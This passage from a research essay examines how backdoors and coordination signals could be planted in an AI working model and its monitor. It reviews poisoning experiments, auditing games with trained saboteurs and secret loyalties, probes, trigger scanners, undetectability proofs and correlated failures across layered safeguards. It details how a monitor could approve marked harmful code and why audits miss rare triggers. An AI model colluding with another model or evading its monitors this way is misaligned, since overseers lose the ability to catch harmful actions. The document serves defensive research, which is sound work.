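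Simple triggers seem to avoid most of this. The Llama models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly still refused harmful requests when given something similar to the trigger. Zhan and colleagues ran 100 tests without the trigger at each stage they checked during reinforcement learning, and the hidden behaviour never appeared. But 100 tests cannot rule out rare misfires. A model that misfired 3% of the time would still pass all 100 about once in 20 attempts. A popular coding model might handle a million requests a day, and even a 0.01% misfire rate would then produce 100 unexplained incidents daily.

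A response can also be too narrow. If a signal works only in familiar contexts, it may fail when the scheme depends on it. In the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model of Zhan and colleagues, the backdoor worked 20% of the time when the trigger appeared at a random point in the task, but only 2% of the time when it appeared at the first opportunity.

*Phantom Transfer* shows that it is hard to control how broadly a planted attitude applies when using subtler methods. Some of its results suggest that the attitude affected other behaviour, although Banerjee cited it as a case in which that didn't happen. After training on the Catholicism data, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism 64% of the time, and either Catholicism or a closely related faith 88% of the time. Draganov and colleagues also trained models to favour Catholicism only when a question mentioned Reagan. Mentions of Reagan had the strongest effect,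 but mentions of the United States also raised the rate. The reverse, a preference for Reagan triggered by mentions of Catholicism, worked much less well.

Wide generalisation can help the attacker, since models that choose their own harmful actions need a goal that carries over to unfamiliar situations. But it is difficult to make a goal generalise that widely while keeping its effects hidden until the signal appears, and none of these experiments achieved both.

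### The same signal in two models

Teaching one signal to several separately trained models is probably one of the easier steps. Souly and colleagues trained 48 models from scratch, giving each 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and all 48 learned the same hidden response even though they were not built from a shared earlier model. One set of poisoned web pages might therefore plant the same signal in several companies' models, if each company collected the pages and its filters let them through.

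The conditional version of *Phantom Transfer* goes a little further because it worked across model families. A single dataset gave the same Reagan-dependent preference to four models from OpenAI, Google and the Allen Institute for AI.

But Souly et al. and Draganov et al. tested each model alone and supplied the trigger themselves. For a scheme to work, one model has to produce the mark during its own work, and the other has to notice it among everything else it reads. The two models would also go through different later training, which might weaken one model's planted behaviour much faster than the other's. Companies also replace their models at different times. If a developer retires the monitor and trains a new one, the working model may go on producing a mark that the new monitor doesn't recognise, unless the poisoned material also reached that monitor.

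Most research on backdoors divided among cooperating agents does not fill this gap, because it concerns a different kind of attack. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which a manager agent gives jobs to several others. The attacker had hidden parts of a harmful program in the agents' tools, and a separate component assembled the parts after the agents had finished. In 2,082 runs across five language models, the agents picked up at least one part in 981 runs, and the attack succeeded in 428 of those, or 43.6%. The success rate ranged from 14.5% to 72.1% depending on the model. A detector that monitored runs in progress flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, typically with 12 steps still to go, and raised a false alarm on about 1% of runs that contained no hidden parts.

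These agents had no hidden training, did not need to recognise one another, and carried the hidden parts without knowing it. The 43.6% therefore doesn't show how often a trained-in scheme would succeed. The 99.5% doesn't show how often defenders would catch one either, because the detector relied heavily on the unusual appearance of the hidden parts. Fernandez Arias and colleagues point out that a model backdoored through fine-tuning might leave no such trace.

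*Colluding LoRA* (2026) puts the divided parts into trained weights, as add-ons that each seem safe alone but weaken a model's refusals when a user combines them. But the parts end up inside one model, so the paper does not show two models responding to each other.

In the missing experiment, researchers would train a signal into two models, give each model to a separate team that knows nothing about the signal, and let both teams complete their usual post-training. The researchers would then have the models work together and count how often both respond to the signal, how often only one does, and how often either responds when the signal is absent. They would need to repeat this at several model sizes, because survival showed no clear trend with size in the three models that Zhan and colleagues tested, and those results give little basis for predicting what would happen in a much larger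 model. Success would be far more worrying if the signal had been planted with a few hundred documents than if an attacker had supplied both models.

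## Whether a planted scheme can be found before it is used

A signal that survives later training in both models does no harm if the developer finds it before the models start work. The simplest way to look for it is to give the models many tasks and watch what they do. This finds common faults but can miss a rare one.

### Why ordinary tests miss rare triggers

Suppose a fraction *f* of all inputs switches on a hidden behaviour, and testers try *n* inputs chosen at random. Each input misses with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that at least one of them switches the behaviour on is:

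**P(found) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n***

If one input in a million triggers the behaviour, 100,000 tests have about a 10% chance of finding it, and 3 million tests have about a 95% chance. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/*f* tests, where *f* is the fraction of inputs that trigger the behaviour. A backdoor that responds to its trigger only some of the time takes more tests to find. One of the models that Zhan and colleagues retrained responded 20% of the time, and at that rate testers would need 15 million tests instead of 3 million.

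More tests help only if the trigger occurs in the kind of text that testers draw from, and a designer can pick one that doesn't. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lowercase letters, so testers are unlikely to find a particular one by chance. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model on a sample of ordinary applications, and it does well. The sample would not reveal that the company has arranged for a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, to guarantee approval.

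Some triggers are less exact than their designers intended, which gives testers some help. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that part of a trigger often activated the planted behavior. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. They add that an attacker could use further training to make a model ignore partial triggers.

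A scheme that involves two models is also hard to find by testing. Suppose a working model marks its harmful code, a monitor approves anything with the mark, and the mark appears in 1 task in 1,000. Testers who give the monitor only code from honest sources will never see it misbehave. If they test the two models together on 3,000 tasks, the scheme will probably operate at least once, but the monitor will approve the harmful code just as it approves most other code. The testers will notice only if they check the code themselves, which they could do by testing the working model alone.

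### Audits that question the model

Auditors can improve their chances of finding a hidden behaviour by choosing questions likely to expose it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* measures how much they need to know for this to work. Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, only when the user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit one particular politician. Models of every size showed this behaviour in about 70% of new conversations that met both conditions. They showed it at most once in 40 conversations when the user was not extreme, and at most once in 100 when the politician was someone else.

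Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only their inputs and outputs, which is called a black-box audit. They used five techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the start of its answer
- writing the start of its supposedly private reasoning
- dropping the chat format so that it simply continued a text
- letting it write both sides of a conversation

For each technique, they collected 30 answers at each of five levels of knowledge. The table shows the share of those 150 answers that revealed the loyalty, after the researchers removed false alarms by hand.

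| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also the principal, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the condition and the principal | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

An auditor who knew what sort of user to imitate, but not whom the model served, still found nothing. Most attempts failed even when the auditor knew both. Zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, so a much longer audit might have found something.

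The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which an AI agent audits a model through long conversations. They ran 20 audits for each model at each level. Petri's scores did not reliably separate the loyal models from untampered ones until the auditor was given both the condition and the principal. The loyalty then appeared in 40% to 50% of audits, but the smallest untampered model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. Detection may have been difficult partly because the planted loyalty was unreliable in unfamiliar conversations. A skilled attacker could probably make it more reliable, which would serve the principal better but might also give auditors more evidence to find.

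Auditors who have only a list of possible principals can test each one against each plausible condition. With 25 names, 100 conditions and 20 audits per combination, that comes to 50,000 audits, which Lamerton and Roger consider too many to run without some way to narrow the options. The search would not help find a coordination signal that serves no particular principal, because the only information that improved detection in this study was the principal's identity.

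### Checking the training data

The same study found a more promising method. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on poisoned conversations diluted with ordinary ones. They kept the number of times each model saw a poisoned example at about 48,000 and varied only the poisoned share of the data. They then asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each training set were, on a five-point scale.

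| Poisoned share of the training data | Loyalty appeared when intended | Revealed to auditors who knew the principal | Conversations with the highest concern rating | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 0.7% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 0.7% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 3 | 1 |

Diluting the poisoned data did not clearly weaken the loyalty, and the audits remained almost useless. The data check became less precise but still found a poisoned conversation when the poisoned share was lowest, which is enough to start an investigation. A random sample of 100 conversations at that share contains only about three poisoned ones, so the check probably missed most of them.

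These conversations were easy to recognise because they openly encouraged violence. Data that teaches a monitor to approve marked code might contain nothing worse than a lenient review, and *Phantom Transfer* showed that a filter can miss poisoned text even when its designers know what to look for. Sampling also works badly when planted documents make up a smaller share of the data, so a developer would have to scan the whole set. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted made up 0.00016% of the text for their largest models. If all the documents were about the same length, an auditor would need a random sample of nearly 2 million to have a 95% chance of including a planted one.

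A simple signal also needs fewer poisoned examples. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a fixed-trigger backdoor the same way. It worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty took about 60,000 to reach 70%. But the backdoor sometimes responded to inputs without the trigger, up to 21% of them early in training and still 1% after 16,000 examples. At 1%, 300 ordinary tests would have a 95% chance of finding it. An attacker who uses a simple signal to keep the poisoned data small and hard to find may therefore make the backdoor easy to find by testing the model.

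### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another team tries to find out what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, while methods that examined the model's internal activity could recover the hidden objective. The essay on intentional loyalties points out that finding the training data behind the objective also helped.

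Anthropic ran a similar game to test the audit it performs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two versions without this training. They used Petri to produce about 2,100 test conversations from 700 starting instructions, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

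The auditor correctly identified all five models. He put the chance that each of the three saboteurs was trying to sabotage the company above 97%, and put it below 50% for each of the two other models. Petri's own reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Petri had recorded clear evidence against the other two saboteurs, including statements that they intended sabotage, but lost it when summarising thousands of conversations. The auditor found this evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

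Several features of the game made the sabotage easier to find. Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide, and the sabotage spread to some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. The auditor also knew roughly where to look, since the target was Anthropic's own work. Treutlein and colleagues point out that models would be much harder to catch if they merely worked less well, in ways that resembled honest mistakes. Auditors would then have to compare average performance over many tasks, which Anthropic had not seen its automated auditors do effectively.

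The audit could find a saboteur that acted openly on some kinds of coding work, even one that did so in less than 1% of cases. But it would have had only a 0.2% chance of encountering a trigger that appears in one in a million conversations, even if all 2,100 conversations had involved the same model.

One result from the game suggests that a compromised monitor would be hard to recognise. The most notable misbehaviour by a model without sabotage training was a clearly false and misleading report it gave while acting as a monitor. If an ordinary model sometimes does this, one wrongly approved program is weak evidence that a monitor has a partner. Auditors would need to show that the approvals depend on some feature of the programs, which requires examples with and without that feature.

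### Signs inside the model

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* concludes that audits of a model's inputs and outputs probably need support from checks on its training data and internals. A common way to check internals is with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers it produces as it reads and writes. Researchers fit the weights so that the sum rises when the model is about to do something of interest.

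Probes have done well on the models from the *Sleeper Agents* research. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews results in which probes scored above 99% AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour higher than a randomly chosen normal case. Guessing gives 50%. Some of these probes were built from general pairs of contrasting examples that did not include the trigger.

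A high score of this kind doesn't mean that a developer can find the backdoor in advance. The probe reacts when the model is about to misbehave, so someone or something has to supply the trigger first. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore object that it is unrealistic to expect to have a set of prompts that activates the backdoor. On a working system, a probe is more like an alarm, which could still prevent harm if it stopped the monitor's approval from taking effect.

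A probe on the monitor alone might be enough to find a planted scheme, because the monitor has to react when it reads its partner's mark. The usual probes might miss that reaction, though. They detect signs that a model is about to do something harmful, and a monitor with a simple trained response may treat the mark as one more reason to approve.

Two studies of harmless triggers suggest that defenders should be careful about what they look for. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used triggers that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. With sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features, the researchers could separate prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so turning off a suspicious feature might leave the backdoor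 working.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a Latin phrase that switched it from English to French. Inside the model, the trigger's signal travelled separately from the features that normally represent a text's language, so a search for signs of French in the middle of the network would have missed it. Similarly, if a designer had planted a scheme that made a monitor approve programs containing a secret mark, a search for the monitor's normal approval process might miss an approval caused by the mark.

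### Recovering the trigger

A defender who could extract the trigger from a model would not have to wait for it to appear. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built for this purpose relies on the tendency of models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It prompts the model with only the markers that normally come before a user's message, using 510 different settings, and the model often reproduces poisoned training examples. The scanner collects phrases that keep recurring and tests them for three effects that triggers tend to have:

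- The model processes the trigger largely in isolation from the rest of the prompt.
- Its output becomes more predictable.
- Its answer differs sharply from the one it would otherwise give.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed phrase, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also succeeded on five of six models that wrote insecure code in response to a trigger. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner's user doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour but does need the model's files, so a customer who can only send the model questions could not use it.

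Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner mainly for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's underlying idea on a backdoor triggered by a theme, an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the theme, and that text would not have activated the backdoor.

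The scanner examines one model at a time, which is no obstacle if that model memorised examples containing the mark. The later steps are a bigger obstacle to finding a planted scheme. For fixed phrases, the scanner tries each candidate mark with a small set of simple questions, and for insecure code it measures how many security flaws the model writes. A monitor that responds to a mark only while reviewing code might answer the simple questions normally. To catch it, a developer would have to put each candidate into programs with known flaws and see whether the monitor's verdict changed. None of these studies tried this modest extension of the method.

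Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of the trusted original it came from and measures how strongly the changes affect each token in the vocabulary. Because all retraining affects some tokens more than others, it then compares these measurements with those from a handful of ordinary retrained versions. For 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, one with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

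Reading the weights is well suited to finding a scheme between two models, because the auditor needs neither the partner model nor the conditions that trigger the scheme. The method should apply most directly to the monitor, which has to recognise the mark. The working model has to write the mark, and its trigger may be something else. But once the auditor has found a candidate mark in the monitor, it is easy to search the working model's past output for it.

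The method also has serious weaknesses. It needs a clean original to compare with, and an attacker who poisoned pre-training would have tampered with the original too. Attackers who knew the method could defeat it, in one case without weakening the backdoor. Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters, and the TrojAI research programme, which Khilar cites, concluded that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex models.

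### Reading two models at once

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) is the study that comes closest to searching for the link between two models. Molinari and Bettineschi used a technique that translates a model's activations into words it is disposed to say, even if it never says them. These words correspond to directions in what they call the J-space. In most test scenarios, four agents worked on a task in public, and two of them had private instructions to work against it together.

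In one part of the study, every agent was a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. Just before they replied, 86 of 100 colluding agents had words about misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their J-space, compared with 33 of 100 agents in the same positions with honest instructions. Words about remorse separated the groups best, appearing in 51 colluding agents and 3 honest ones.

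Molinari and Bettineschi then looked for words that only two agents shared. The colluding pair shared such a word in 35 of 50 runs with collusion, but some pair also shared one in 4 of 50 honest runs, a false alarm rate of 8%. That rate is too high for most practical uses. If 1 run in 1,000 involved collusion, a developer would investigate more than 100 honest runs for each colluding run the test caught.

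A second experiment shows that this internal activity affected what the agents did. In a card game, one agent used harmless-sounding remarks to tell its partner whether the remaining cards were favourable. When the researchers swapped the words for two possible messages inside the receiving model, it misread unfavourable hands as favourable 57% of the time, compared with 2% without the swap.

They also built a detector, J-PACT, that needs no examples of collusion to learn from. For each concept, it computes:

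**pair score = how strongly the two agents share it − how strongly, on average, either shares it with the others**

It treats negative scores as zero and adds up the evidence over several rounds. The table compares its average AUROC over four models with that of probes trained on labelled examples of collusion.

| Test | J-PACT | Trained probes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the same role | 0.921 | 0.993 |
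| Hidden messages in a card game | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Agents with different roles | 0.519 | 0.729 |

When agents had different roles, J-PACT scored little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Each agent also spoke only once in that test, so the roles may not explain the whole drop. But the method assumes that honest agents have the same role and run on the same model, because agents with related jobs share concepts for innocent reasons. A working model and its monitor have different jobs by definition and may be different models. If they are the only two agents, there are also no others to compare them with, so the score has no second term to subtract.

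The colluding agents in these tests had read their instructions shortly before they acted. A model with a planted response has no such instructions in its context and may not represent anything it does as concealment. This could be tested by running the same comparison on models that had learned a signal in training. Molinari and Bettineschi also took their measurements while the agents were working together, so in its present form the method could find a scheme before release only if the developer's tests happened to trigger it.

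### What the undetectability theorem covers

Some backdoors are impossible to detect in a precise mathematical sense. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the tampered model from one that honest training would have produced. Let *D* be any test that runs in a reasonable time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The requirement is that:

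**| P(*D* flags a tampered model) − P(*D* flags an honest model) | is negligible**

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The first applies to an auditor who can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside the model. It uses digital signatures, which others can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that an auditor without the key cannot feasibly find a single input on which the tampered model and the original differ. This is a stronger result than the calculation for rare triggers, because choosing test inputs cleverly doesn't help either. It assumes that nobody can forge the signatures.

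The second result holds even against an auditor who has the complete model and its training data. It covers two simple kinds of classifier that start from randomly chosen features, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, including one about lattices, cannot be solved efficiently. Most cryptographers would accept such assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

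The theorem proves that some undetectable backdoors exist, but not that every practical backdoor is undetectable, and the Microsoft scanner found 36. The second result also doesn't cover large language models. According to Khilar, later work has extended such results to more complex networks, including some image models, but it still assumes that the attacker constructs the weights, which someone who only poisons public text cannot do. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors from data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

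Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that attackers who rely on poisoned examples are more limited because they have to teach the model a rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If the model can learn the rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number can repeat the training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot plant it this way. In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both sides could learn a rule with a simple secret, and neither could learn one built on a hard mathematical problem.

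The argument covers attackers who affect the model only through the labels on its training examples, not insiders who can write directly to the weights. It concerns reconstructing the rule rather than noticing that a backdoor exists, and it applies only if the defender already has examples of the trigger. Kaneko suggests that these could come from adversarial testing or investigations after an incident.

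A scheme between two models is also harder to protect with cryptography than the bank's backdoor. The dishonest company can keep its secret key on its own computers, away from the bank's auditors. A working model that produces valid marks without outside help needs everything required to make them in its weights or in the text it receives, and the developer has both. Finding a key among billions of weights may still be very difficult, but Goldwasser's theorem no longer guarantees that it is impossible. If somebody outside supplies each mark, the key can stay secret, but the marks must pass through the developer's systems, where logs may record them. A few dozen recorded marks might be enough to reconstruct a simple rule, though the models would already have used it by then.

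## When one attacker has reached the working model, its monitor and the trusted model

A developer who can't rule out a hidden signal in the working model can still rely on the monitor and the trusted model to catch its harmful actions. These checks are much less reassuring if one attacker has reached all three models, because the attacker has also arranged for the other two to approve those actions.

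### Why developers count on several layers

Developers combine safeguards because they expect all of them to fail together much less often than any one fails alone. The idea comes from hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that physical wear tends to break parts independently, so duplicate parts can make equipment much more reliable. Software faults come from design rather than wear, so duplicates help only to the extent that they fail at different times.

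Even hardware built in triplicate can fail all at once. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of such a system.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI safety. If a developer uses ten techniques that always fail together, the last nine add no protection. The paper concludes that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails separately from the others to a more reliable one that fails along with them.

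### What a shared cause does to the odds

Nobody has measured the real probabilities, so this example uses illustrative ones. Suppose the working model, the monitor and the trusted model each have a 0.1 probability of being compromised. If the three risks are independent, the probability that all three are compromised is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001.

Now suppose that 20% of each component's risk comes from one shared cause. That cause has a probability of 0.02 and compromises all three components whenever it occurs. Let *c* be the probability of the shared cause and *q* the probability that something else compromises a given component. Then:

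**P(all three) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*³**

Each component's total risk stays at 0.1 if *q* is about 0.082. The probability that the attacker has reached all three is then about 0.02, roughly twenty times the figure for independent risks. The table shows how this probability changes with the size of the shared cause.

| Share of each component's risk from the shared cause | Probability of compromising all three | Compared with independent risks |
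|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001 | 1 time |
| 1% | 0.002 | 2 times |
| 5% | 0.006 | 6 times |
| 20% | 0.021 | 21 times |
| 50% | 0.050 | 50 times |
| 100% | 0.100 | 100 times |

A fourth component with the same risks would barely help. It would cut the independent figure from 0.001 to 0.0001, but with a 20% shared cause the probability would only fall from 0.0205 to 0.0200. Making each component harder to attack separately wouldn't help much either, since halving *q* would only lower the total from 0.0205 to 0.0201. Halving the shared risk would nearly halve the total, to 0.0105.

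The example probably understates the difference for a planted scheme. The figure of 0.001 covers three unrelated compromises, perhaps by three different attackers, but a planted scheme also needs the models' signals to match. A monitor that approves one mark doesn't help a working model that writes another. Matching signals are very unlikely unless something connects the attacks, so nearly all the risk of a planted scheme comes from shared causes.

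The attacker may not need to compromise all three. If the trusted model receives only the work the monitor flags, a monitor that approves marked code keeps that code away from the trusted model. The probability of compromising both the working model and the monitor is 0.01 if their risks are independent, and about 0.027 with the 20% shared cause. The trusted model protects against this attack only if it also checks some of the work the monitor approved.

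### Five shared causes

One attacker could reach several components in at least five ways. The table shows which components each way would affect. Its entries are inferences from how developers usually build models, not counts of real attacks.

| Shared cause | Working model | Monitor | Trusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common base model:** the developer adapts one model for several jobs | Yes | Yes, if it has the same base | Only if it has the same base |
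| **Common training data:** several models learn from the same poisoned text | Yes | Yes, even if another company trained it | Yes, unless its data is older than the poisoned text |
| **One model writing or grading another's training data** | Yes, if a compromised model helped to train it | Yes, if a compromised model helped to train it | Not if its training ended before the compromised model existed |
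| **One team or pipeline:** the same people or systems can alter every model | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless they can't change the stored copy |
| **One supplier:** one company provides every model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most direct way to reach all three models is through a base model they share. Every model adapted from it starts with whatever the attacker planted, though later training may weaken it in some of them.

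An attacker can reach otherwise unrelated models through training data they have in common. In the attacks that Souly and colleagues tested, the poisoned share of the data mattered little, even when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, a commercial model, through OpenAI's service. The same poisoned documents might therefore affect both a small monitor and a large working model, although the two usually learn from very different amounts of text.

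Whether a model learns a backdoor can also depend on its clean training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a model trained on a small set of poisoned examples may fail to learn a backdoor, but can learn it reliably when the same examples are mixed with clean ones of the same task and format. The clean examples make it easier for the model to identify the trigger as the relevant feature. Two models that share poisoned examples may therefore behave differently, so a developer who sees no effect in the monitor can't conclude that the same examples were harmless in the working model.

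A compromised model might corrupt another model if it writes or grades that model's training data. For example, a compromised working model that writes examples for the monitor might teach it to accept the working model's mark. It might also pass on a trait through examples that look unrelated to that trait, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. An honest monitor that helps to train the working model doesn't create this problem.

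An attacker inside the training pipeline may not need any of these routes. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that such an attacker could compromise the monitor directly. It reports a 2026 finding that a few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens another model's inputs and outputs.

Using one supplier usually introduces several of the other causes. A company might give its monitor a different base model, different data and a different team, but its senior executives might still have authority over all of them. A government that can pressure the company might also reach every model the company makes.

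### Programs that fail together

Software engineers have tested whether separate development produces independent failures. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. The method is much less useful if the versions all fail on the same inputs.

For their 1986 study, Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that would read radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 versions. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran them all on the same million inputs.

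Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Using two universities didn't prevent this. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a computer rounds its numbers.

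Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Testing may also remove unusual faults and leave the common ones. The second explanation would be bad news for AI developers, because audits might remove flaws unique to one model and leave those that several models share.

Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one fairly small program. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence would suggest, not that it never works. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done.

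*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

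Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, even though they came from different companies and models and were written in different languages. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but they took the shortcut of finding the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. Voting removed most of the unusual failures but left many of the shared ones.

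### Shared mistakes and shared sabotage

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the second, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

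Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that trend continues, a working model and its monitor may become more alike in their mistakes as AI improves, even though both make fewer of them.

Different models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. The paper concludes that asking all three models gives only slightly more information than asking one.

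A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 12 models to write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. A developer who uses a second copy of the same model as a monitor, with different instructions, therefore gains little independence. The programs' failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs,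 such as those at the limits of what a problem allowed.

These studies measured correlations between models' ordinary mistakes, which are poor evidence about sabotage. A low correlation doesn't rule out common-mode compromise, because two models that make completely different mistakes might still both respond to a planted mark that never appeared in the test. A high correlation doesn't establish it either, since two models might make nearly identical mistakes simply because they learned from the same textbooks.

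An attacker who has compromised only the working model could exploit mistakes that it shares with an honest monitor, by having it hide harmful code in the kind of error the monitor also tends to miss. This attack would be less dependable than a planted signal, since the monitor might notice the error, but it requires no access to the monitor's training.

### When the checking tools are compromised

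In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described an attack that reached both a program and the means of checking it. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a program that a computer can run. Thompson showed that someone could alter a compiler so that it added a hidden flaw to certain programs and passed the alteration on to any new version of itself that it built. The source code of both the compiler and the programs could look entirely harmless.

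According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), Thompson tried this on an experimental victim and gained full access to the victim's computer without a password. The victim didn't notice even after examining the finished programs, because the altered compiler had also tampered with the tool used to examine them. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's conclusion that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they can't trust.

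AI developers face a similar problem when they use models to filter training data, grade answers, run audits and summarise the results. If an attacker has compromised the model that does this work, each check may confirm the others' mistakes. A compromised model that helps train its successor could also pass on a planted response, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its alteration.

Software engineers found a remedy for Thompson's attack. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed using a second compiler from a different source to check the suspect one:

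1. Use the second compiler to build a new compiler from the suspect compiler's source code.
2. Use this new compiler to build the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The compiler built in the first step may look different from the suspect one because a different tool produced it. But if both tools work correctly, it should behave as the source code specifies. The compiler built in the second step should then be identical to the suspect compiler, provided nobody has tampered with either and the build process always gives the same result. If the two are identical, an attacker could have escaped detection only by making a matching alteration to the tool used in the first step. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, added a formal proof and demonstrated the method on three compilers, including the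 widely used GCC.

The method has no exact equivalent for trained models. It works because two different compilers should eventually produce the same program from the same source code. But two models trained on the same data from different starting random numbers will have different weights, and both may be acceptable, so there is no single correct set of weights to compare them with.

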